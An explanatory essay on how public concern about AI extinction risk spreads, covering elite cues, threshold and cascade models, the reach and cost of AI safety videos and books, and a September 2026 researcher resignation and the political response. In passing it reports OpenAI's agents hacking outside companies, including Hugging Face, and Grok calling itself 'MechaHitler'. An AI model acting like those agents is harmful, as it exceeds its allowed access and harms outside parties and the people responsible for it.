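Most people have no time to study AI, taxes and foreign policy for themselves, so they form their views using elite cues, which are signals from politicians, experts or commentators they trust. Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) sets out an influential model of how these cues work, called Receive-Accept-Sample. People receive political messages, and those who follow politics receive more of them. They accept messages that fit their existing loyalties, if they know enough to tell which ones fit. When a pollster calls, they average across whatever considerations are "immediately salient or accessible to them" rather than recalling a stored opinion (the book's "response axiom," quoted in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare). An answer about AI extinction may therefore depend partly on that morning's news.

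*What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) supports the model with a 2008 survey of registered voters. In the best-informed quarter, 84 percent of those who favored higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no restrictions on abortion, compared with 27 percent of those who did not favor the taxes. The two issues have no obvious logical connection, so Zaller suspects that many people take their opinions as a package from the politicians they trust. He concedes that informed people might also reach these combinations through their own values.

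The model predicts that concern about extinction from AI will be similar in the two parties as long as leaders on both sides sound alarmed. In September 2026 Republicans heard Ted Cruz call the danger frightening, and many Democrats heard much the same from Bernie Sanders. But President Trump's opposition to new rules gives Republicans a different cue about policy. Support for regulation should therefore split along party lines before concern does, and the split should be widest among people who follow politics closely. If well-informed Republicans still supported strict rules as strongly as Democrats after years of opposition from their own president, that would be strong evidence against the model.

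By 2012 Zaller thought he had overstated the importance of opinions formed this way. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz had shown that presidents and candidates can persuade their supporters to adopt a position, but that the supporters then give it little weight in elections. "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it," Zaller wrote. A rise in concern about AI after a senator's speech might therefore not change how people vote.

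Zaller had also underestimated how often politicians follow the public. In 1963 President Kennedy believed that voters would throw him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time did not show such strong feeling, but Kennedy acted as if it existed, and Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right. Similarly, a senator who begins to warn about AI may be responding to public worry that polls have not yet picked up, so it is hard to tell whether the senator is leading the public or following it.

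### Thresholds for speaking

According to Max Tegmark, people were afraid to discuss slowing AI down. They may already have been convinced and only waiting for others to speak up. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) worked out what happens when each person waits for a different number of others to act. His main example was a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to saying in public that AI could end humanity.

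A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. It depends on everything that makes acting more or less appealing, including conviction, job security and fear of ridicule. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks up unprompted, which prompts the person with threshold 1. Those two prompt the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

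If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still speaks, but nobody is willing to speak second, so the process stops at one. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. A poll would find almost no difference between the two groups, but an observer would see everyone speak in the first and only one person speak in the second. An organizer could get everyone in the second group to speak by persuading just one of the two people with a threshold of 2 to speak early. That would make two speakers, which is enough for the other person with that threshold, and everyone else would follow.

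If r(t) is the share of people who have spoken by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The spread stops at the first point where F(r) = r. In the original group, when 1 percent have spoken, 2 percent have thresholds of 1 percent or lower, so the number grows. In the altered group, F(1%) is still 1 percent, so the spread stops there.

The result also holds for less contrived thresholds. Granovetter tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. About six of the 100 people ended up acting when their thresholds varied only modestly, but the number jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation, a measure of that variation, passed about 12.2, although the average was still 25.

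Chance also affects whether concern spreads. If groups of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, about 37 percent of the groups will contain nobody with threshold 0, so nobody will act. In another 14 percent, one person will act and no one will follow. The same population can therefore produce no action on one occasion and widespread action on another, even if its opinions haven't changed.

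Friends can lead a person to act sooner than the size of the crowd alone would. In one of Granovetter's examples, a person will act once half the crowd has, and 48 of 100 people have acted. The person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have acted, and counts each friend twice. The weighted total is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so the person joins in. A letter signed by colleagues may influence AI researchers in the same way.

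The 2023 extinction statement fits the model well, because people with high thresholds could sign it without speaking out alone. But almost any surge of public statements can be made to fit afterward. The model is more useful for predicting that such surges can occur with little or no change in private belief.

Granovetter explains that the model would be uninteresting if people mostly reacted to the same event and not to one another. When it starts to rain, people on a street put up their umbrellas at about the same time, but most are reacting to the rain. In his terms, nearly all thresholds are then 0 or 100 percent. The equivalent of rain for AI might be the July 2026 episode in which OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" a week later may have been following their colleagues, or each may have drawn the same conclusion from the news.

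Researchers can estimate thresholds from the order in which people act. Granovetter describes a 1977 test by David Dozier, who used the dates on which women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from the women's characteristics in 18 villages and used them to predict the outcome in the other five. The model did far better than standard methods when those characteristics explained more than half the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Granovetter advises caution because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their choices. Researchers could run a similar test for AI using the dates on which legislators first mentioned extinction.

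### Copying other people's judgments

People in the threshold model may have made up their minds and still wait for others to act. In an information cascade, people follow others because they think the others know something they don't. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that sensible people who do this can all end up wrong.

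In their model, people take turns choosing between two answers that start out equally likely, such as "this danger is real" and "it is not." Each person has some evidence of their own, called a private signal, and sees what earlier people chose but not why. Suppose each signal is right 60 percent of the time, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced flips a coin.

The first person has only their own signal, so they choose correctly with probability 0.6. The second person can infer the first person's signal from that person's choice. If the second person's own signal agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the second person flips a coin. The two people can therefore both be right, both be wrong, or choose differently.

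| First two choices | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) | 0.48 |
| Both wrong | 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) | 0.28 |
| One of each | 0.6 × 0.4 × ½ + 0.4 × 0.6 × ½ | 0.24 |

Suppose the first two people both say the danger is real, but the third person's signal is that it isn't. The first two choices are about 1.7 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't (0.48 / 0.28). The third person's signal is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger isn't real as if it is (0.6 / 0.4), so the third person also says it is real. The fourth person learns nothing from that choice, because the third would have made it with either signal. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that.

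If the first two people disagree, their signals cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore 0.28 + (0.24 × 0.28) + (0.24² × 0.28) + …, which equals 0.28 / (1 − 0.24), or about 37 percent.

One person acting alone would be wrong 40 percent of the time, and a cascade of a million people does hardly better. If 101 people revealed their private signals and took a majority vote, they would be wrong about 2 percent of the time. The cascade does worse because people stop revealing their signals once they start to copy others. More accurate signals help, but about 19 percent of cascades still go wrong when each signal is right 75 percent of the time.

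A cascade depends on little information, so a small amount of new information can overturn it. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a New Mexico village where growers were offered a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent within two years because the villagers decided it tasted worse. Repeated public evidence usually corrects mistakes. When signals are right 75 percent of the time, releasing about ten pieces of public evidence along the way raises the chance that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade from 81 to 98 percent.

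If concern about AI spread in a cascade, people would adopt or dismiss the extinction claim after seeing a few prominent people endorse or reject it, and modest news could reverse their view. Concern that survived a series of credible reassurances would count against the model. The people who take a position first matter most, especially if others consider them better informed. In 2023 two of the best-known AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, took opposite sides, which should have made it harder for any single cascade to start.

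The cascade model assumes that people see others' choices but not their reasons, whereas both sides of the AI debate have published their arguments at length. The model therefore describes people who see only that a famous scientist signed a letter better than it describes people who read the scientist's reasons and look for mistakes. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review by some of the same economists, notes that observing others can combine people's information efficiently or stop them from learning entirely.

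### Repetition and social pressure

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) combines copying with fear of disapproval. It builds on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, people who express a belief make it easier for others to call to mind and therefore more plausible, which leads more people to express it. Repetition alone can have a similar effect, so one person making a claim many times can partly substitute for many people making it once.

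Some of the people who repeat the belief don't hold it. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran called it preference falsification when people publicly express a preference that differs from their private one, and knowledge falsification when they misrepresent what they think is true. An official who thinks a pause in AI development is foolish but endorses it to please an audience falsifies a preference. A researcher who privately fears extinction but laughs along when colleagues mock the idea falsifies knowledge.

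Kuran and Sunstein show how insincere statements can produce real belief. Their example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built around a chemical waste dump. Two residents say that the site is dangerous. A third has doubts but agrees to avoid seeming callous. A fourth hears three alarmed neighbors, doesn't know that one is pretending, and becomes sincerely afraid. As open skeptics become rarer, those who remain begin to wonder whether they have missed something obvious.

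An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may also express concern to avoid looking careless if the public becomes worried. Kuran and Sunstein call this reputational insurance. It may be why some politicians describe AI as terrifying but propose nothing, since the warning carries little risk for them and would make them look wise after a disaster.

Activists often try to start these cascades, and Kuran and Sunstein think that most of them believe what they say. Public fear of a danger can depend more on how much attention it gets than on how many people it kills. Collisions with deer killed 100 people in the United States in 1996, but few Americans feared deer the way they feared waste dumps. The French widely accepted nuclear power while many Americans were alarmed by it, although the technology was much the same in both countries.

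In an availability cascade about AI, people would give higher odds of extinction the more often they heard the claim, even without new evidence. Polls from 2023 to 2025 fit this poorly, because concern hardly changed while the claim was widely repeated. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that repetition has limits. In the 1980s, a significant share of the people at greatest risk of AIDS did not change their behavior despite constant coverage of the disease.

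In *Fear of Democracy*, a critique of Sunstein's work on risk, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue instead that people's cultural worldviews shape which dangers they take seriously. If so, a warning about AI would alarm people who already distrust large corporations but not those who admire industry, however often both groups heard it.

### Why reach is weak evidence of truth

Once a cascade has started, it amplifies a true warning as easily as a false one. In the 60 percent example, hearing one person's independent judgment that a danger is real should raise an undecided person's estimate from 50 to 60 percent. Seeing a million people in a cascade should raise it to only 63 percent, because nearly all of them are copying. Lichtenberg applied the same reasoning to the September 2026 resignation, which reached far more people than earlier, very similar warnings.

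The same reasoning applies to dismissal. The laughter in the White House briefing room in 2023 was no better evidence that AI was safe than a viral post is evidence that it is dangerous. Kuran and Sunstein point out that the process that exaggerates small risks can also hide serious ones, and that campaigns often do good by forcing debate on long-neglected problems.

If a hundred researchers each studied the question before learning what the others thought, their judgments would be much better evidence than millions of people sharing a post. But counting the names on an open letter overstates the evidence, because many signers have read the same books, worked at the same few companies and talked to one another.

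### Data that would tell the models apart

Concern can rise after a burst of publicity under all of these models, so a single poll can't distinguish them. Researchers would learn more by interviewing the same people every month, asking how likely they think extinction is, how high they rank the risk, whether they have mentioned it to anyone, and who last mentioned it to them. If the risk's rank followed the volume of coverage while its estimated likelihood stayed flat, that would favor agenda setting. A rise that began with close followers of the news and reached their friends weeks later would favor the two-step flow. If opinion moved only after a party leader spoke, and only among that leader's supporters, elite cues would be the better explanation.

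Comparing anonymous and published answers would help separate belief from willingness to speak. Researchers could divide AI employees or legislators at random, promise anonymity to half, and tell the rest that their answers would be published. If thresholds were driving a surge, alarm would jump in the published answers but stay flat in the anonymous ones. In an information cascade, both would rise together. An availability cascade that began with social pressure would show up first in the published answers and later in the anonymous ones, as people came to believe what others had only pretended to believe.

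Reassuring news would also help distinguish copied concern from concern expressed under social pressure. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that conformity enforced by punishing dissenters grows stronger as more people join, whereas an information cascade, in which people copy others they take to be informed, stays fragile however large it becomes. If a respected group of worried researchers announced that a central part of the danger had been solved, copied concern should fall quickly, while people under social pressure would go on expressing alarm.

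Experimenters could also show one group only the number of experts who signed a warning, another only the experts' reasons, and a third the same short claim several times from one source. If the number alone changed minds, people would be copying, and if the repeated claim did, the cause would be availability. To distinguish copying from separate reactions to the same events, researchers would need to know who had seen other people's responses before giving their own. Social media companies are best placed to find out, because they can record which posts a user saw before sharing one.

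## What part do podcasts, videos, books and films play?

An argument about extinction from AI can pass through several media on its way from specialists to the general public. For example, a researcher explains it at length on a podcast, someone posts the most striking minute, and other commentators react to the clip. If the exchange attracts enough attention, reporters write about it, and an interviewer can then ask a politician to respond. The argument usually gets shorter along the way. A three-hour interview has room for reasons and objections, but a clip may include only the conclusion, and a news story only a single phrase.

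Several of these steps happened almost at once in spring 2023. *Widening Overton Window*, the LessWrong discussion, lists Lex Fridman's podcast interview with Yudkowsky alongside the pause letter and the TIME article. The hosts of Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast, asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about the letter and about long-term risk. But when Peter Doocy raised the argument at the White House, he took his question from the letter and the article, not from a podcast.

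### How *AI 2027* traveled

Daniel Kokotajlo's group published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. About a million people visited its web page in the first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers addressing major global problems. On May 15, New York Times podcast host Douthat (2025) questioned Kokotajlo about the scenario in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. The newspaper also ran an edited transcript, so the conversation reached column readers as well as podcast listeners.

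Later that month, Vance said on the same program that he had read the scenario. He may have found it without Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, but that interview probably made the subject more likely to come up. The title of Vance's episode, The New York Times' *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, did not mention AI.

Commentators focused on different parts of Vance's conversation with Douthat. thezvi, in *AI #117*, called Vance's remark about *AI 2027* a good surprise. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* focused on a different exchange, in which Douthat set existential risk aside and asked how people would respond to "a sense of their own obsolescence." Vance answered that productivity is good, which the essay described as an answer for a venture capitalist, not a politician from Ohio. Readers of the two newsletters could therefore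 get opposite impressions of how seriously the vice president took AI.

After Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, 80,000 Hours used his remark to promote it. Later in 2025, the organization released a YouTube video about the scenario, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, which opens with the remark. It then played the video's audio on its podcast to introduce an interview with Kokotajlo. When Kokotajlo discussed a follow-up scenario with 80,000 Hours in July 2026, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduced *AI 2027* as something millions of people had read, including Vance.

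The sequence is well documented, but it does not show what each step contributed. Vance might have read the scenario even if Douthat had never interviewed its author, and the video might have done as well with a different opening.

Podcast hosts also interview politicians, and reporters quote the answers. The headline of Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) came from an interview with Bryce Crawford, a Christian podcaster who had asked Vance about the "end times." Vance was uneasy about some uses of AI and about treating it as a person, but someone who saw only the headline could easily think he was predicting an apocalypse.

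### How large the audiences are

80,000 Hours expected its video *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million, according to the organization's review of its video program. Its second long video, about the episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler," had 2.7 million. Messinger and Floyd (2026) reported in *New Video* that the two had passed 10 million and 3 million views by March 2026, when they announced a third video, about Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

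The first video probably did well largely because it was about *AI 2027*. A BBC World Service video about the same scenario also did unusually well for its channel, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna did about eight times as well as her average. 80,000 Hours made its second video with much the same team and budget, but it drew less than a third of the views. The scenario is a story with characters and an ending, so viewers have a reason to keep watching that they may not have with an explanation of the same argument.

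*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached seventh place on The New York Times' combined print and e-book nonfiction list and eighth in hardcover nonfiction, according to the forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. These ranks compare the book's sales with those of other books that week, but don't measure how many people read it. The post also says that a large part of the LessWrong community had tried hard to get the book onto the list, which means some of the buyers already agreed with it.

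The book probably mattered more as something for prominent people to talk about. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review of the book's first year, lists praise from Whoopi Goldberg, a host of the daytime talk show The View, and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser and right-wing podcast host. Their audiences share few trusted commentators. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held the book up in Congress. Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote the book, and the highlights they chose leave out hosts who ignored it.

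Films have a stronger reputation for changing public debate. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, and documentaries such as *An Inconvenient Truth* and *Blackfish* as films that drew more attention to their subjects. *The AI Doc*, which opened in American theaters on March 27, 2026, seemed a good candidate to do the same. Its director, Daniel Roher, interviews people who fear extinction and the heads of the leading AI companies while preparing to become a father.

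Few people saw the film in theaters. It took $646,020 in 786 theaters on its opening weekend and $1,271,825 in its first two weeks, according to The Numbers' box-office data for *The AI Doc* (2026). If tickets averaged $12, about 106,000 people went in those two weeks, and the opening weekend drew about 23 people per theater per day. Even if everyone stayed for all 104 minutes, they watched for a total of about 184,000 hours, compared with 1.4 million hours for the first 80,000 Hours video. The film went on sale for home viewing on April 14, so its total audience is larger.

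| Work | Audience | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, web page | About 1 million visitors | First few weeks, spring 2025 | 80,000 Hours |
| *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* | 8.9 million views | December 2025 | 80,000 Hours |
| Same video | More than 10 million views | March 2026 | Messinger and Floyd |
| "MechaHitler" video | More than 3 million views | March 2026 | Messinger and Floyd |
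| *The AI Doc*, US theaters | $1.27 million in tickets | April 9, 2026 | The Numbers |

Short clips can also reach a large audience, though most viewers don't watch to the end. Michael Trazzi, who posts excerpts from AI interviews on TikTok, published figures showing that his most popular clip, featuring former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had about 1.4 million views. About 217,000 viewers (15.5 percent) watched to the end, and about 11,000 followed his account. His audience was older than TikTok's reputation suggests, with 61 percent over 35, and about a third were in the United States.

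### What a minute of attention costs

Campaigners with limited money want to know which of these channels is the best value. 80,000 Hours calculates this by dividing a video's total cost by the hours people spent watching it. *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* cost about $50,000 directly and took about 450 hours of staff time. Including the organization's valuation of that time, the total was roughly $160,000, or 11 cents for each of the 1.4 million hours watched. The "MechaHitler" video cost slightly more and came to 39 cents an hour.

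Trazzi supplied his figures in a dispute over a more ambitious comparison. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, set out to rank AI safety channels on YouTube and TikTok as the charity evaluator GiveWell ranks health charities. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

Views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the minutes that people spent watching. Where creators did not supply their own data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that the average view covered 33 percent of the video. The other three terms are judgments:

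- Qa is the quality of the audience. A person chosen at random from the world's population counts as 1, and someone with more influence or money, or at a turning point in a career, counts as more.
- Qf is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a longtime explainer of AI safety on YouTube.
- Qm is how closely the message matches what the funder wants to tell people, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match.

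Suppose 300,000 people each watch a third of a 10-minute video that cost $8,000. That is a million minutes of viewing, or 125 per dollar. If Qa is 4, Qf is 0.4 and Qm is 1, the score is 200 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For the same viewing time, a Qa of 12, which Abramovitch and Chen gave Miles's audience, would raise the score to 600.

They found that good channels produce about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, they estimate that promoting an existing video on YouTube buys about 8 minutes per dollar. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement, at $8 million for 120 million American viewers, also buys about 8, or 24 if each American viewer counts three times. Neither comparison includes production costs. Mox, which was recruiting video creators for a paid fellowship, used a figure of about 120 minutes per dollar in its publicity.

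Video's advantage over advertising is large enough to hold even if the estimates are far off, but the ranking of individual channels could change. Trazzi objected that Abramovitch and Chen had estimated his TikTok viewing time at about a tenth of the true figure. Even using their estimate of his costs, $26,000, he calculated 160 minutes per dollar, compared with their 18. Miles replied that they had overstated his funding by a factor of 3.3 and left out his popular videos on another channel, Computerphile. He calculated that they had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12. Chen answered that the higher cost was meant to include the value of unpaid work.

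The ranking depends on the unit as well as the data. When another commenter reranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, compared with 36 for the 80,000 Hours channel. Abramovitch defended counting minutes, arguing that people rarely act on a video of a minute or less. He said he would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, pointed out that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short video than for a view of a longer one, which suggests that they expect short videos to have less influence.

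That may be right for a funder who wants viewers to change careers. In an election, though, each voter has only one vote, so a campaign would usually prefer a hundred thousand people who watched for ten minutes to ten thousand who watched for a hundred, even though cost per minute counts the two audiences equally.

Newspapers may be about as cheap as video. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that places articles about extinction risk in the press, estimated 254 minutes of reading per dollar. The estimate assumes that people spend 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one. It also relies mostly on circulation figures, which the founder acknowledged may be too high because people who buy a newspaper don't read every page.

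### Why views are hard to interpret

A video's view count can overstate its audience. Someone who starts a video on a phone and finishes it on a laptop can count twice, and someone who gives up early also counts. The average view of *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* covered 29 percent of its length. That average would result if every viewer left after about ten minutes, having heard part of the argument. It would also result if 2.6 million views ran to the end and the rest stopped almost immediately, in which case most of the audience would have heard none of it.

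The 33 percent assumption can also overstate viewing time for long interviews. Trazzi says that viewers watch an average of only 12 percent of his most popular podcasts, which would make the estimate nearly three times the actual figure. But Nathan Labenz, who hosts *The Cognitive Revolution*, told Abramovitch and Chen that he gets more engagement from people who only listen, whom YouTube does not count.

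A channel's total views can also combine very different material. Abramovitch and Chen initially credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views. Trazzi pointed out that this was the total for the institute's whole channel. He attributed about 12 million of those views to three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and perhaps 1 million to the podcast. He added that some podcasts inflate their totals with paid advertising, which tends to leave a video with many views but very few likes.

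Even an exact count of viewers would not show whether a video had persuaded anyone, because people choose what they watch. Suppose 10 percent of a population is already very worried about AI, and worried people are five times as likely as others to watch a video about it. About 36 percent of the viewers will be very worried before it starts. A pollster would therefore find viewers much more worried than everyone else even if the video had changed nobody's mind.

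Praise from viewers has the same flaw. About 97 percent of the ratings on *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* were likes, but people who dislike videos about AI catastrophe mostly don't click on them. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety creators, and all of them mentioned Miles. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos. But Abramovitch met nearly all of the 50 at two San Francisco gathering places popular with AI researchers, where he was much more likely to find people Miles had persuaded than people who had lost interest in his videos.

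YouTube also selects the audience by recommending videos to people it expects to watch them. 80,000 Hours sent its first video to its 500,000 newsletter subscribers. The share of people who clicked on the video when YouTube showed it to them then rose over time, which the organization takes to mean that YouTube had found people who liked it even more than the subscribers did. The video probably reached many people who had never heard of 80,000 Hours, but they may already have been watching videos about technology or disasters.

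Endorsements had a less visible effect. Hank Green, a popular science YouTuber, urged his followers to watch the "MechaHitler" video twice so that YouTube would show it to more people. 80,000 Hours found no obvious jump in views afterward, though many commenters said they had subscribed because of him.

The organization acknowledges that it lacks good data on who watches or whether the videos change what people do. Other movements have the same difficulty. A commenter who evaluates animal charities told 80,000 Hours that there are many documentaries about animal welfare but no clear evidence that they are a cost-effective way to help animals.

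Some interviews may also matter because a few of their listeners are influential. Chen wanted to include the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the ranking because heads of state are among his fans, while Abramovitch thought too few of his episodes were about AI safety. An interview that changes one senator's position affects policy more than one watched by thousands of people who will never mention it to a politician, but a count of views gives the senator the same weight as everyone else.

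### What people searched for

Searches are a useful check, because a person has to be curious enough to type the words. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation and elsewhere published data showing that searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low. *AI 2027*, the first 80,000 Hours video and Yudkowsky and Soares's book were all out by then. The researchers conclude that works like *AI 2027* can win attention for a while without producing public engagement.

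The low search figures make it seem unlikely that millions of viewers left these videos eager to learn more about extinction, though some may have searched instead for "superintelligence," for the book's title or for a researcher's name. Google Trends, the usual public source, reports searches relative to the busiest point on a chart rather than as a number of people, so a small but real increase can appear as a line near zero.

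People who watch videos may also have little need to search the web. Only about 4 percent of the traffic to *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* came from outside YouTube. A viewer who wanted more could click on the next recommended video, which would not appear in web search data.

The search data also end before *The AI Doc* opened and before OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies in July 2026. To find out whether those events made people more curious, researchers would need to chart weekly searches for several related phrases and compare them with searches for AI products, which rise whenever a company releases a popular new model.

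## Why did one resignation in September 2026 spread so far?

On the evening of September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first major stage of building a language model. In seven posts, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that senior people expressed more fear in private than in the press.

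Coxon also tried to explain why people with such fears keep building. He wrote that many at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to get there first because they expected everyone else to act irresponsibly. He thought no private company should take that gamble. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies, but said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake.

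Colleagues backed Coxon that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate," Lichtenberg reports.

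Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low (City AM, *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*). He worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that help build more capable successors. Within days, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

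### How many people saw it

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by September 9, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported that it had passed 150 million by the next afternoon, and paddo counted 169 million on September 13. About two-thirds of that total therefore came within roughly a day.

Lichtenberg compares Coxon's resignation with two earlier ones. In May 2024 Jan Leike left OpenAI, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," and his post drew 6.1 million views. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team with a warning that "the world is in peril." His post had about 1 million views after 48 hours, compared with more than 150 million for Coxon's.

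The figures for the earlier posts are less certain. Lichtenberg's article discloses that Fortune's journalists used generative AI for research and that an editor checked the facts. paddo, a personal blog, says Coxon's post had 28 times the views of Leike's, which implies about 6 million for Leike, but it may have taken its figure from the same source. Even if Leike's post had 12 million views, Coxon's would still have had about 14 times as many. The Sharma figure depends on Lichtenberg's article.

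As with videos, views are a poor measure of how many people a post reached or persuaded. Lichtenberg at one point treats them as "over 100 million accounts," which ignores repeat views. The writer Claire Berlinski saw only "a minor social media brouhaha" and predicted that it would have no effect in Congress, in a note introducing Josh of Arc (2026), in *What the Hell Happened This Week?*

Other signs suggest that the warning reached people who don't normally follow AI. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Forlini, who covers AI, heard about the post in a group chat of reporters who cover neither AI nor technology, which she said had never happened before. These are anecdotes, but they give some indication of who the warning reached, which view counts don't measure.

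### Politicians' reactions

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for action, according to Solender. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said Washington needed to "wake up." Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell," pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks during an appearance on The View, Reuters reported.

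President Trump said on that Thursday he had no concerns about extinction, and later called the danger a hoax. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers then told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that other Republicans dismissed the warnings as a money grab.

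In London, the former minister Darren Jones wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on September 9 to ask for a multinational treaty on AI. The letter, also addressed to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, cited Hubinger's comments, Manx Radio reported. Two days later, more than 70 members of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support a ban on building superintelligence. By September 16, Parliament had invited Coxon to give evidence, according to *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026).

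Some of this would have happened without Coxon. Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their plan to ban superintelligence on September 3 (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). The British bill that the 70 parliamentarians supported also came before his posts. Alex Sobel, a Labour member, introduced it on September 8 (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026), and it was already past midnight in London when Coxon posted. ControlAI, which published the parliamentarians' letter, had won more than 100 supporters for an earlier statement, so it could probably have found many of these names anyway. Jones's letter is better evidence of the posts' influence because it cites one of them.

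The alarm also had limits. The House had only four more days in session before the election, and its Republican leaders planned no broad AI bill. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of whoever made them.

### Comparing the cases

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is a useful fourth case, although it was not a resignation and has no comparable view count. Lichtenberg judges that neither the letter nor the earlier departures produced as fast a response from both parties as the September resignation did.

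| Warning | Views | US opinion on data centers | Public support from serving colleagues | OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Barely an issue | Nothing comparable to Hubinger's reply | Had not happened |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | Turning to majority opposition | Nothing comparable to Hubinger's reply | Had not happened |
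| "Pacing the Frontier," July 2026 | No figure | Majority opposed | More than 1,100 signers | Disclosed a week earlier |
| Coxon, September 2026 | 169 million in five days | Majority opposed | Hubinger, Marks, Benton | Disclosed seven weeks earlier |

Coxon's post had all three advantages, so comparing it with Leike's or Sharma's can't show which advantage mattered. The July letter also had all three but did not set off the same reaction, which suggests they were not enough by themselves.

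### Hostility to data centers

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public was ready to hear bad news about AI companies. By September, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centers rapidly was not a good thing. Gallup and The Economist/YouGov each found that at least 71 percent opposed having one nearby, which made data centers less popular to live near than nuclear plants. When Leike posted in May 2024, there was no such backlash to help the post spread.

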